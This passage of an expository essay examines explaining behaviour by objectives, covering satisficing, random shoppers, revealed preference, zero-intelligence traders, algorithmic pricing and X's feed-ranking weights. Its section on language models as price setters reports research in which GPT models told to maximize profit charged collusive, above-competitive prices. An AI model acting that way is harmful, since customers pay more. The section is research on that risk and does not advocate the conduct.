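where β is the weight an investor gives to consumption next year relative to this year, and D measures how far their beliefs are from the true probabilities. (D is the relative entropy, which is zero for correct beliefs.)

For example, Ann and Bob trade on an event whose true probability is 50% each year. Ann knows this and has a β of 0.95, so she scores −0.051. Bob thinks the probability is 60%, but he is more patient, with a β of 0.98, and scores −0.041. Bob ends up with nearly all the wealth, even though he misjudges the probability every year. If investors can't trade on some events, people with less accurate beliefs may survive even when they are only as patient as everyone else.

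### Settling for good enough

Simon thought that people usually decide what would be good enough and take the first option that meets that standard, rather than looking for the best one. He called this satisficing. *The economic consequences of homo economicus* (Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer, 2013) quotes his 1956 conclusion that organisms adapt well enough to satisfice but do not generally optimize.

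One reply is that satisficing is a way of maximizing once we count the cost of searching. Suppose someone is selling a house, offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and $100,000, and each offer costs $2,000 to obtain. The best plan is to accept the first offer of at least $80,000, which leaves the seller with an average of $80,000 after search costs. A seller who accepts anything over $60,000 averages $75,000.

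So a satisficer can do exactly what an optimizer would do, but only with the right standard. Finding that standard requires information about the likely offers, which is also costly to get, and the seller would then have to work out how much of it is worth getting. The reply can also be tested. If the cost of obtaining an offer rises to $8,000, an optimizer should immediately lower the standard to $60,000. Simon expected people to adjust their standards through experience, so a satisficer might hold out for $80,000 until the bills accumulated.

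### Shoppers who choose at random

In 1962, the economist Gary Becker showed that one of the main predictions of utility maximization, that people buy less of a good when its price rises, would hold even if nobody maximized anything. Suppose shoppers each spend exactly $100 on two goods, X and Y, and pick at random among the combinations they can afford. If X costs $2, they can buy anything from 0 to 50 units, so they buy 25 on average. The average is 50 at $1 and 12.5 at $4. For a budget *I* and a price *p*, it is *I*/(2*p*).

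Peck (2004), in *Teaching the Law of Downward Sloping Demand and the Becker Irrationality Argument*, simulated 43 such shoppers on a spreadsheet. They bought an average of 14.5 units at $4, 22.7 at $2 and 42.6 at $1. Of the 14 shoppers whose individual purchases Peck lists, four bought less when the price fell from $2 to $1.

A higher price also makes shoppers poorer, which alone could explain the fall in demand. Becker removed this effect by raising the budget just enough for shoppers to afford their old average purchase. If Y costs $1, that purchase is 25 units of X and 50 of Y. When the price of X rises from $2 to $4, the same purchase costs $150. With that budget, random shoppers buy 18.75 units of X on average, still fewer than 25. Becker got a similar result for shoppers who try to keep buying whatever they bought before, because those who bought the most X can no longer afford as much.

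The random choices don't have to be evenly spread. Peck (2006) shows that if shoppers with budget *I* spend an average share *a* of it on X, at price *p*, their average purchase is *aI*/*p*, however much individual choices vary. A single shopper who maximized the utility function *x*ᵃ*y*¹⁻ᵃ would buy the same amount, so the average looks like the result of maximizing that function even though none of the shoppers has it.

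Random choice and utility maximization both predict that demand falls as price rises, so observing this doesn't show which is right. Becker acknowledged the problem. In a passage quoted by Fresh Economic Thinking, he wrote that the main evidence that households act as if they were rational could equally support saying they act as if they were irrational.

Becker thought he was defending standard economics, but the statistician Cosma Shalizi argues in *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018) that Becker had shown its assumption of maximization to be superfluous. The predictions come from budgets, which belong to what Simon called the outer environment, so market prices and quantities need not reveal what people want. This seems right about demand curves. Sundstrom (2014) similarly warns against reading efficiency into Becker's remark that markets can be "quite rational" when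 households aren't. Shoppers who choose at random buy less of a good when its price rises, but many of them end up with things they don't want.

However, Econlib points out that Becker's argument works only when a change directly limits what people can choose. For example, if the police catch more burglars, burglary is still possible, so people who chose at random would commit as many burglaries as before, while people who weighed the risks would commit fewer. Israel Kirzner also objected that Becker explained how shoppers respond to prices but not how the prices come about.

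### Looking for a stable utility function

In *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*, Moscati and Tubaro (2011) call the as-if defense weak and argue that it has harmed the design of experiments. A better experiment compares several choices by the same person. Revealed preference theory, begun by Paul Samuelson in 1938, treats a purchase as evidence that the buyer likes what they bought at least as much as anything else they could have afforded.

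Suppose someone has $100 to spend on each of two days. On Monday, X costs $2 and Y costs $1, and she buys 40 X and 20 Y. On Tuesday the prices are reversed, and she buys 20 X and 40 Y. On each day she could have bought the other day's combination for $80, so she seems to prefer Monday's combination on Monday and Tuesday's on Tuesday. No stable utility function that increases with the amount of each good can explain both choices.

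Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that such cycles are the only obstacle. A cycle is a chain of purchases in which the buyer could have afforded the next purchase each time, the last leads back to the first, and at least one step would have saved money. If a finite set of purchases contains no cycle, then some stable utility function explains all of them. Afriat's proof gives each purchase *i* a utility *U*ᵢ and a positive number *λ*ᵢ, the value of an extra dollar, such that for every other purchase *j*,

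*U*ⱼ ≤ *U*ᵢ + *λ*ᵢ(*c*ᵢⱼ − *c*ᵢᵢ),

where *c*ᵢⱼ is the cost of purchase *j* at the prices the buyer faced when choosing *i*. Such numbers exist exactly when there is no cycle, and one can build the utility function from them.

Hardly anyone is perfectly consistent, so researchers use Afriat's efficiency index to measure how far choices are from fitting any stable utility function. When working out what the buyer could have afforded, they reduce every budget by the same proportion until the cycles disappear. The index is the largest share of the original budgets that leaves no cycles. For the woman with $100 it is 0.80, because with a budget of $80 she would have saved nothing by choosing either day's alternative. Roughly, she wasted up to 20% of her budget compared with someone who had a stable utility function.

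A high score means little if random choices would also produce one. A random shopper facing Becker's two budgets ($100 when X costs $2, and $150 when it costs $4) produces a cycle only one time in six. Experimenters therefore give each person many overlapping budgets.

Choi, Kariv, Müller and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave 25 such budgets to each of 1,182 people from a Dutch household panel. The participants divided each budget between two accounts, knowing that only one would pay out and that both were equally likely to be chosen. Their average consistency score was 0.88. People who scored one standard deviation higher had 15% to 19% more household wealth, even after the researchers controlled for factors such as income and education. This doesn't show that consistency made them richer, but the score does seem to measure something that matters outside the experiment.

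A perfect score doesn't make an objective sensible. Someone who put everything in the first account every time would score 1, even when the second account was much cheaper and just as likely to pay. The utility function that explains these choices depends only on the amount in the first account.

Language models can score very well on such tests. *The emergence of economic rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu, Shan and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 on budget choices involving risk, time, sharing with others, and food. The model was more consistent than human participants, but its consistency depended on how the choices were worded. A utility function fitted to answers under one wording may therefore predict answers under another poorly. Avner Seror's *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) used moral dilemmas in a related test of nearly 40 models. At least one model from each major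 provider answered as if it had approximately stable preferences.

### Where professionals serve

A tennis player who always serves to the same side makes things easy for the receiver, so the best strategy is to choose the side at random with particular probabilities, which is called a mixed strategy. The table gives an invented server's chances of winning the point.

| | Receiver expects left | Receiver expects right |
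|---|---|---|
| Serve to the left | 50% | 80% |
| Serve to the right | 70% | 60% |

At equilibrium, the server goes left a quarter of the time and the receiver expects left half the time. The server wins 65% of points on either side. If serves to one side won more often, the server would gain by using that side more. The theory therefore predicts equal win rates but not equal numbers of serves.

Random choice in the wrong proportions would fail this test. If a server went left half the time, the receiver would do best by always expecting left, and the server would then win 50% of points on the left and 70% on the right. The tennis test can therefore detect a kind of random behavior that would not show up in average demand.

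In *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, Walker and Wooders (2001) examined ten matches between top professionals. They grouped the points by server and by the half of the court from which the player served, which gave 40 groups. The win rates for serves to the left and to the right differed significantly in only one group, when chance alone would produce about two such results. But the players changed direction too often for their choices to be random, a pattern that an alert receiver could exploit. The samples were also small. With 40 serves to each side, for example, a difference in win rates would have to be about 21 percentage points to be statistically significant.

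*Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) used ball-tracking data on nearly half a million tennis serves from more than 3,000 matches to test whether servers win equally often on each side, as the theory predicts. Men's win rates were remarkably close to equal, and women's somewhat less so. Higher-ranked players fitted the theory better than lower-ranked ones, as one would expect if an objective predicts behavior best near the optimum. Players could get close to equal win rates without calculating an equilibrium, by serving more often to whichever side had been winning them points.

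## Explaining market outcomes by incentives and equilibrium

A market price depends on both buyers, who want to pay less, and sellers, who want to receive more. Unlike a chess engine's win, the price usually isn't anyone's objective. Economists explain the price by looking for an equilibrium, a state in which no participant would gain by changing only their own behavior.

### A sales tax

Suppose that at a price of *P* dollars, buyers want 100 − *P* units of a good and sellers offer *P* units. The two amounts match at $50, where people trade 50 units. The government then takes $10 from every sale. If buyers pay *P*, sellers keep *P* − 10 and offer that many units, so the amounts now match when

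100 − *P* = *P* − 10,

which gives *P* = 55. Buyers pay $55, sellers keep $45, and sales fall to 45 units. Nobody wanted this. Buyers would rather pay $50, sellers would rather keep $50, and a government that hoped for $500 from 50 sales collects only $450.

The calculation assumes that we know how much people would buy and sell at each price, that nobody is big enough to move the price alone, and that the price settles where the two amounts match. It doesn't use anyone's reasons for buying, the order of the trades or the steps by which $50 became $55. The demand curve could even come from shoppers who choose at random, as Becker showed. But the result does depend on the options people have. If sellers had exactly 50 units and had to sell them all at any price, buyers would still pay $50 and sellers would keep only $40.

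The assumption that the price settles where supply equals demand needs the most support. Textbooks often imagine an auctioneer who calls out prices, adjusts them until the two match, and only then lets people trade. Sunder (2022), in *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, calls this a fiction rarely observed in practice.

### Traders who bid at random

A double auction is more realistic. Buyers post bids and sellers post asking prices whenever they like, and a trade happens when a bid meets an asking price. The economist Vernon Smith found in 1962 that when small groups of people trade this way, prices quickly approach equilibrium. In a 1993 study, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced the people with very simple programs to test how much this result depends on the traders' intelligence.

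The version that Sunder describes had six buyers and six sellers, and the trading strategy took one line of code. Each seller asked for a random amount between its cost and $200. Each buyer bid a random amount between zero and the good's value to that buyer. The programs had no memory, didn't learn and didn't look for the most profitable price, so Gode and Sunder called them zero-intelligence traders. They also tested traders that could trade at a loss.

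The table shows the efficiency of five such markets, meaning the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders achieved. The figures come from *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009).

| Traders | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 | Market 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, losses allowed | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.7% | 48.8% | 86.0% |
| Random, no losses | 99.9% | 99.2% | 99.0% | 98.2% | 97.1% |
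| People | 99.7% | 99.1% | 100.0% | 99.1% | 90.2% |

Simulated traders that made random offers, but never at a loss, did about as well as human traders, and better in the fifth market. Gode and Sunder were so surprised that they spent months looking for a software error.

Avoiding losses isn't enough to explain the result. Tubaro (2009), *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, gives an example with five buyers, who value a unit at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and five sellers, whose costs are 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. If the three buyers with the highest values trade with the three sellers with the lowest costs, the total gain is 15. But if each buyer trades with the seller whose cost is 1 below the buyer's value, all five trades are profitable and the total gain is only 5.

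The auction makes such pairings unlikely by giving priority to the highest bid. A random bid between 0 and 10 beats a random bid between 0 and 4 four times out of five. The mistakes that do happen often tend to be cheap. Suppose a seller with no costs has one unit, one buyer values it at 1, and a large crowd values it at *v*, which is less than 1. Somebody in the crowd will bid nearly *v*, so the crowd wins with probability *v*. The loss is then 1 − *v*, and the expected loss is

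*v*(1 − *v*),

which is never more than a quarter. Sunder gives the same worst case, an efficiency of 75%, for an auction in which only buyers make offers. Letting sellers make offers too raises it to 81%. With the same random traders, an auction that ends after a single round can have an expected efficiency of only 50%.

### How much credit the rules deserve

Gode and Sunder treated the ban on losses as a budget constraint that the market imposes. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that no market could impose it. An auction house can stop a buyer with $100 from bidding $120. But it doesn't know whether the good is worth only $60 to that buyer, so it has no reason to forbid a bid of $90. Buyers have to refuse bad deals themselves, which takes a small amount of self-interest.

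This objection seems right. In the table's fourth market, avoiding losses raised efficiency from 48.8% to 98.2%, and replacing the programs with people added less than one percentage point. The experiment therefore shows that traders needn't *maximize* profit, but not that they can do without any concern for it. Sunder now says roughly the same, that a weak pursuit of self-interest may be enough.

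The random traders were also much worse at reaching the equilibrium price. Gjerstad and Shachat found that the median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for random traders, 1.70 for people, and 1.74 for programs that learned from earlier offers which prices others would accept. Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten had already shown that random traders' average price is close to equilibrium only when the supply and demand curves are about equally steep, as they are in the tax example. According to *Time Matters* (2021), Cliff found that random traders are also less efficient than people when the curves differ, for example when the supply curve is flat.

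Efficiency doesn't measure how the gains are divided among traders. *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders* (2021) notes that Gode and Sunder themselves found individual profits further from their equilibrium levels with random traders than with people. The rules of a double auction therefore provide most of the information needed to predict total gains, but predicting prices or individual profits requires knowing more about the traders.

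Traders that are good at pursuing their own profit can make a market less efficient. In a 1990 tournament at the Santa Fe Institute, the winning program waited while others negotiated, then stepped in to trade when a bid and an asking price were close together. It did well against a mix of other programs. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* describes later simulations in which profitable programs became more common. Efficiency was low once programs like the winner were in the majority, because they relied on others to negotiate.

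### When incentives leave the outcome open

Even when everyone's aims are known, there may be more than one equilibrium. Suppose the traders in a town can meet on Saturday or Sunday, and each wants to come when the others do. Their aims imply that they will all come on the same day, but not which day. Unlike the sex ratio in Sober's example, the day depends on history, because traders come on Saturday if they did last week.

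An economy can also have several sets of equilibrium prices. Excess demand for a good is the amount people want to buy minus the amount people want to sell. In the 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that an economy's excess demand can take almost any shape, even if every person maximizes utility. Apart from complications when a price is close to zero, the only general restrictions are that excess demand is continuous, that it doesn't change when all prices double, and that the total value of what people want to buy equals the total value of what they want to sell.

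This is surprising because rationality restricts each person's choices, for example by ruling out the cycles that Afriat studied. But a price change makes some people richer and others poorer. When wheat becomes more expensive, a farmer with a full barn has more to spend and may want to eat more wheat, while a family that has to buy it eats less. Total demand depends on who owns what and how they spend their wealth. A mathematician who can choose everyone's tastes and possessions can make these effects add up to almost any curve.

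With two goods, for instance, the excess demand for one of them could be

*z*(*p*) = −(*p* − 1)(*p* − 2)(*p* − 3)

over a range of prices that includes 1, 2 and 3, where *p* is its price in units of the other good. Supply equals demand at all three of those prices. If the price rises whenever people want to buy more than others want to sell, and falls in the opposite case, a price of 1.9 will fall to 1 and a price of 2.1 will rise to 3. Everyone has the same tastes and possessions in both cases, and everyone maximizes utility.

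The theorem shows what is possible without showing how common it is. Debreu proved in 1970 that almost every economy has only a finite number of equilibria, so economists can still work out how a small tax would shift the current one. The tax example avoided the problem because it covered only one market and assumed that demand falls steadily as the price rises.

Tubaro connects the theorem to the random traders. Together they suggest that individual rationality may be neither sufficient nor necessary for orderly markets. The theorem strongly supports the claim that it is not sufficient. The evidence that it is not necessary is weaker, because the random traders reached high efficiency only when they could not trade at a loss.

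### Two firms, one objective, many prices

Firms that compete repeatedly can also have several equilibria, some of them much worse for customers. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues studied learning programs in a market that Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, later reused with language models. Each of two firms has a cost of 1 per unit. In the later version, firm 1 sells

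*q*₁ = 100 × e^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − *p*₂)/0.25) + 1]

units if the firms charge *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the same formula applies to firm 2 with the prices swapped.

| Prices | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge 1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| Firm 1 charges 1.66, firm 2 charges 1.92 | 41.2 | 20.0 |

If the firms compete only once, the equilibrium price is 1.47, which economists call the competitive price in this setting. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge 1.92. Two separate firms competing once can't sustain that price, because either could earn more by charging less.

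Firms that compete repeatedly can sustain high prices. Suppose each firm charges 1.92 until the other undercuts it, and 1.47 forever afterwards. A firm that undercuts earns a profit of 41.2 for one period and 22.3 in every later period. Neither firm gains from undercutting if it values each period's profit at least about 40% as much as the previous period's. But charging 1.47 in every period is also an equilibrium, and so are many arrangements in between. The assumption that both firms maximize long-run profit is therefore consistent with both high and low prices.

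### Learning programs that charge high prices

Calvano and colleagues gave each firm a program that used Q-learning. Each program kept a table estimating the long-run profit from each price it could charge, given the latest prices. After each period, it adjusted the estimate for the price it had charged. It usually picked the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tried a random one. Eventually, the programs settled on prices above the competitive level, although nobody had programmed them to cooperate. After a price cut, they charged less for several periods and then gradually returned to high prices, as though punishing the cut.

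Researchers disagree about whether the pursuit of profit explains these prices or they are an accident of how Q-learning works. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) reports that Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel analyzed the method in 2022 and found no immediate reason to believe that it would easily lead to collusion. Fish and colleagues cite the three among critics who point out that Q-learning programs need long, costly training and that competitors could easily exploit them.

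Old estimates can keep prices high by accident. Suppose a simpler program keeps only one profit estimate for each price. When it last charged 1.66, its rival was charging 1.47, and it earned about 20. Both programs now charge 1.92 and earn 33.7 each. Charging 1.66 would now earn 41.2, but the program's estimate for that price is still about 20, so it stays at 1.92 and never discovers the higher profit. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) reports evidence from John Asker and colleagues that high prices come from updating only the estimate for the price just charged. It also reports a proof that programs don't collude if they update all their estimates together.

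*Learning to Charge More* (2025) summarizes the terms that Calvano and colleagues later introduced for this difference. They call collusion genuine if rewards and punishments keep prices high, and spurious if the programs fail to discover that undercutting would be profitable. They classified their own result as genuine because of how the programs reacted to price cuts and because prices depended on how much weight the programs gave to future profit.

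Other results suggest that how the programs learn matters a great deal. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites work in which Q-learning programs that tried random prices often enough did not collude. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) mentions programs that charged high prices even though they had no way to punish a rival. It also describes an experiment that paired programs from separate training sessions, which differed only in their random numbers. On average, the programs went back to competitive prices. The researchers who ran it concluded that each program had adapted too closely to its training partner. This shows that the programs' cooperation was fragile, but not that it was spurious, since two managers with a private understanding might also fail to cooperate with strangers.

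A better test is whether the program could earn more by changing its policy while its rival's stays fixed. If it could, the pursuit of profit doesn't explain why it keeps its price high. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) studies algorithms that are more advanced than Q-learning and take into account which prices are close to each other. In some runs, they reached high prices at which each program's strategy was the best response to the other's, and did so much faster than Calvano and colleagues' programs. The pursuit of profit explains those prices, given how each program would react if the other undercut it, but not why only some runs ended that way.

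*Learning to Charge More* derives mathematical conditions under which high prices persist among any number of Q-learning firms, and a minimum probability that such prices emerge. It is unclear how much any of this matters to shoppers, because *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* finds little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices.

### Language models as price setters

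Language models can set prices without special training, so one practical objection to Q-learning doesn't apply to them. Fish and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4 compete in runs of 300 periods. Each copy saw up to 100 periods of past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. The researchers instructed each copy to maximize long-run profit, but didn't mention collusion, give the demand formula or reveal that the rival was also a program.

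There were two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One repeated that the model should not undermine profitability. The other said that pricing below the competitor typically sells more. Prices were above the competitive level with both versions, but the first led to clearly higher prices, sometimes above 1.92, and to nearly monopoly profit. The average price with the second was 1.69. Both versions named long-run profit as the top priority, so someone who knew only the objective could not have predicted this difference.

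The models' notes give a clue to the mechanism. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. When Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced a model's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the next price rose by an average of 0.039. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered it by 0.038. These changes are small compared with the 0.45 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, but they show that the plans affected the prices.

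Fear of retaliation was less clearly justified. With the first version of the instructions, when one model cut its price by 0.10, the other typically cut its own by only about 0.01 in the next period. If a rival reacted that mildly to a cut from 1.92 to 1.66, the cut would be profitable, even allowing for later reactions. But the estimate comes from ordinary price changes, and a large cut might provoke a much stronger response. When Fish and colleagues had a model with the first version compete against one with the second, the model with the second version charged less and earned more.

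The researchers also told the models that profit now is better than profit later, which should make cooperation harder to sustain. The average price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685. This is only weak evidence that the models ignored the instruction, because the researchers didn't specify how much better, and even fairly impatient firms can sustain high prices in this market.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had produced the higher prices. The average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, and the median was 1.72, about 55% of the way. GPT-5.2 is far more capable than GPT-4, but its prices still weren't close to either benchmark.

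## Explaining recommender systems by the aim of engagement

A recommender system is software that chooses which posts, videos or products to show each user, and in what order. People often explain its choices by its aim of engagement, meaning users' likes, replies, clicks and viewing time. This looks like an easier case than a market price, because a single company decides what the system rewards. X, formerly Twitter, has even published much of the code behind its feed.

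### How X ranks posts

X calls its default feed For You. As X (2026) describes it, the feed combines posts from accounts the user follows with posts that a machine-learning system finds elsewhere, and a neural network adapted from the language model Grok ranks them all. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, by a blogger who went through a later version of the code with the help of AI, traces what happens when someone opens the app:

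1. The system gathers a few thousand candidate posts. One component returns recent posts from accounts the user follows. Another looks for other posts that seem promising, given what the user has done recently and over the longer term.
2. For each candidate, the network makes about sixty predictions. They include how likely this user is to like the post, reply to it, copy its link or report it, and how many seconds they will spend looking at it.
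3. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results. Unwelcome reactions, such as reports, have negative weights.
4. It adjusts the scores, picks 50 posts, drops any that break its visibility rules and shows 35.

The score in step 3 is

score = Σ *w*ₖ × *p*ₖ,

where *p*ₖ is the predicted probability of action *k* (or the predicted number of seconds) and *w*ₖ is its weight. This has nearly the same form as the expected utility in a strict explanation by objective, with users' reactions as the outcomes and the weights as their utilities. So X's system doesn't just behave as if it were maximizing something. It calculates a score for every candidate and prefers the high ones.

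### A worked example with two posts

Suppose the system has to choose between two posts for the same user. Post A explains how tides work, and post B insults a politician. The weights below are those Social Media Today reported from the code X published in August 2026. The probabilities are invented, and the example leaves out the other predictions.

| Predicted action | Weight | A: probability | A: points | B: probability | B: points |
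|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 3% | 0.015 |
| Repost | 1 | 1% | 0.010 | 1% | 0.010 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.4% | 0.020 | 4% | 0.200 |
| Copied link | 20 | 0.2% | 0.040 | 0.2% | 0.040 |
| "Not interested" | −43 | 0.05% | −0.022 | 0.2% | −0.086 |
| Report | −234 | 0.001% | −0.002 | 0.01% | −0.023 |
| Total | | | 0.096 | | 0.156 |

The insult ranks first entirely because of replies, even though the user is more than three times as likely to like the explanation. But if the predicted chance that the user taps "not interested" on the insult (post B) were 0.34% instead of 0.2%, the explanation would rank first.

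The weight for a report is 468 times the weight for a like. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that the weights multiply predictions about one viewer, not counts of what other people have done, so some people were wrong to conclude that one report cancels out 468 likes. Reports are so rare that they need a large weight to affect the ranking at all.

The later adjustments can reverse the order. The system multiplies the score of a post from an account the user doesn't follow by 0.75, which would lower post B's score to 0.117, still ahead. If post B were also the second post by the same author, the system would multiply its score by a further 0.625, and at 0.073 it would fall behind. X also gives extra weight to predicted replies when the user and the author follow each other, spreads out similar posts, and occasionally lifts a post by a little-known author to about 15th place.

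The weights change often. Peter Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's summary of a release from after late November 2026, lists a weight of 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for "not interested". If the other weights in the table stayed the same, post A would score 0.111 and post B 0.136. Mick also found labels for posts that fish for replies. A labeled post gets no points for predicted replies, which would lower post B's score to −0.064, but he couldn't confirm that X had switched this on.

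### Four things called "the objective"

When people say that a feed's objective is engagement, they may mean the company's aim, its chosen metric, the training target of its model, or the effect on the feed, and these can differ.

The company presumably aims to make money, along with whatever else its owners want. Its metric is the number it uses to judge whether a change to the system worked. In October 2026, Elon Musk announced models that better predict how long users look at a post and whether they read it to the end. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time*, he also claimed that the number of seconds users spend on X was reaching new highs almost every day. Nobody outside the company has verified that claim. Even if it is true, more time on X doesn't guarantee more revenue, since advertisers may leave while users stay.

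The training target is different again. A network that predicts reactions does well in training if its predictions are accurate, whether or not the user enjoys the post. Correctly predicting that a user will mute someone is as much of a success as correctly predicting a like. X favors some reactions over others through the weights it assigns them, which it can change without retraining the network.

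The ranking's effect on the feed is the difference between that feed and an alternative, such as one that shows the newest posts first. This effect depends on the weights, the available posts, the accuracy of the predictions and the visibility rules, so knowing the company's aim isn't enough to work out what the feed will contain. Twitter, for example, probably wanted people to use the platform in both 2023 and 2026, but its weights changed. In the code it published in 2023, one reply counted as much as 27 retweets, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. In August 2026, one reply counted as much as five.

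Published weights aren't enough either, because outsiders can't reproduce the predictions. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* reports that the January 2026 release left out the weights and any information about the training data. The August release restored the weights, but Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, because it didn't want to help people get around them.

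The usual explanation by engagement relies mostly on the metric. Platforms test changes on some of their users and keep the ones that raise the metrics they care about, much as Stockfish's developers keep changes that win test games. A feed developed this way should come to show whatever raises those metrics, even if nobody at the company intended it.

### What the aim should predict

The simplest prediction is that people will use a platform more when it ranks posts for engagement than when it shows the newest posts first. This is a weak test of the explanation, because the company selected its system for that result. The prediction could still fail if the company's tests measured the wrong thing or if users grew tired of the feed.

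A more informative prediction is that the feed will contain posts that people react to but say they don't want, since an angry reply raises the score as much as a friendly one. A system optimized for viewing time should show conspiracy videos only to people who keep watching them, because a user who finds them boring will stop watching. So the aim of engagement doesn't imply that the feed will push everyone toward extreme material.

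Predictions about attitudes are the least certain. A feed may change what people believe or care about just through what it shows them. If the system is trained to raise engagement over a long period, changing their attitudes could also help it do so. This second claim is stronger and needs separate evidence.

### More use

In the largest published test, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to study about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users who had agreed to take part. For three months around the 2020 US election, they gave a randomly chosen group of these users a feed with the newest posts first. This group spent roughly a fifth less time on Facebook and a tenth less on Instagram than users who kept the usual ranking.

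In Twitter's own randomized experiments, people also spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). The prediction therefore holds on three platforms.

The Meta study also found that the chronological feed showed people more content from untrustworthy sources, and the dispute over the study's timing concerns this finding. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Curb Misinformation, but Do They?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its ranking after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. These changes reduced misinformation in the ordinary feed during the experiment, so the comparison made that feed look better than it would have at another time.

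Guess and colleagues had themselves warned that a different period or ranking system might have given different results. The criticism seems right about misinformation, but it hardly affects the finding about time unless the emergency changes made the ordinary feed much more absorbing, which nobody has suggested. Those changes also show that a company can alter its feed considerably for months without changing its long-term aim.

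### Posts that get reactions but that people don't want

Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's ranking favored hostile and emotional posts. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

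A user's feed may contain angry tweets simply because the user follows angry people, which is why the chronological comparison matters. Compared with the newest tweets from the same accounts, the ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations), and the political ones were more partisan and more hostile to the other side (by 0.24 each). If the ratings followed a bell curve, a shift of 0.24 would move a typical tweet from the middle of the chronological feed to about the 59th percentile, and 0.47 would move it to about the 68th. After reading political tweets from the ranked feed, people felt worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations.

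These differences could still reflect what users want. Someone who follows a newspaper may be glad to see only its most alarming stories. So Milli and colleagues asked participants, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it. Participants did not prefer the political tweets the ranking had chosen. When the researchers built a feed from the tweets people said they valued most, it contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, though it may also have shown people more opinions they already agreed with.

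Milli and colleagues expected the ranked feed to leave readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious. They reasoned that platforms test their systems for whether users come back, and that people come back to things that make them happy. Readers did feel happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers knew the objective but still got part of the prediction wrong, because they had to guess which feelings bring people back.

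*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compares X users' values with those in their feeds. According to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the researchers surveyed 715 users about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, and scored the posts in each user's feeds on the same values. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to reach the For You feed than posts that matched them. The researchers attribute this to people being more likely to engage with content they disagree with.

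That is weaker evidence of unwanted posts than Milli and colleagues' ratings, because a survey of general values doesn't measure whether people want to see a particular post. A person who values tradition may enjoy arguing with people who don't, or want to know what they think.

### Why clicks may misstate what people want

Ranking by engagement treats clicks the way revealed preference theory treats purchases, as evidence of what people like. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how this inference fails if people have inconsistent preferences. Their model gives each user two decision-makers, one that impulsively takes whatever is tempting now and one that considers whether the time is well spent.

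In a simplified version, each worthwhile post is worth *v* to the reflective side, and every post costs *c* because the user could be doing something else. After each worthwhile post there is another with probability *q*. Once they run out, the reflective side wants to leave, but the impulsive side scrolls on with probability *p* at each step. The user then sees 1/(1 − *q*) worthwhile posts and *p*/(1 − *p*) others on average, and the visit is worth

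(*v* − *c*)/(1 − *q*) − *c* × *p*/(1 − *p*).

The table takes *v* = 3 and *c* = 1.

| Feed | Worthwhile posts | Other posts | Total seen | Value of the visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (*p* = 0.5) | 10 | 1 | 11 | 19 |
| More tempting (*p* = 0.9) | 10 | 9 | 19 | 11 |
| Very tempting (*p* = 0.96) | 10 | 24 | 34 | −4 |
| More worthwhile (*p* = 0.5) | 18 | 1 | 19 | 35 |

The more tempting feed and the more worthwhile one both get the user to look at 19 posts, but the second is worth more than three times as much to the user. A company that counts only posts seen can't tell which of the two it has built. If it keeps making the feed more tempting, the count rises while the value of a visit to the user falls below zero.

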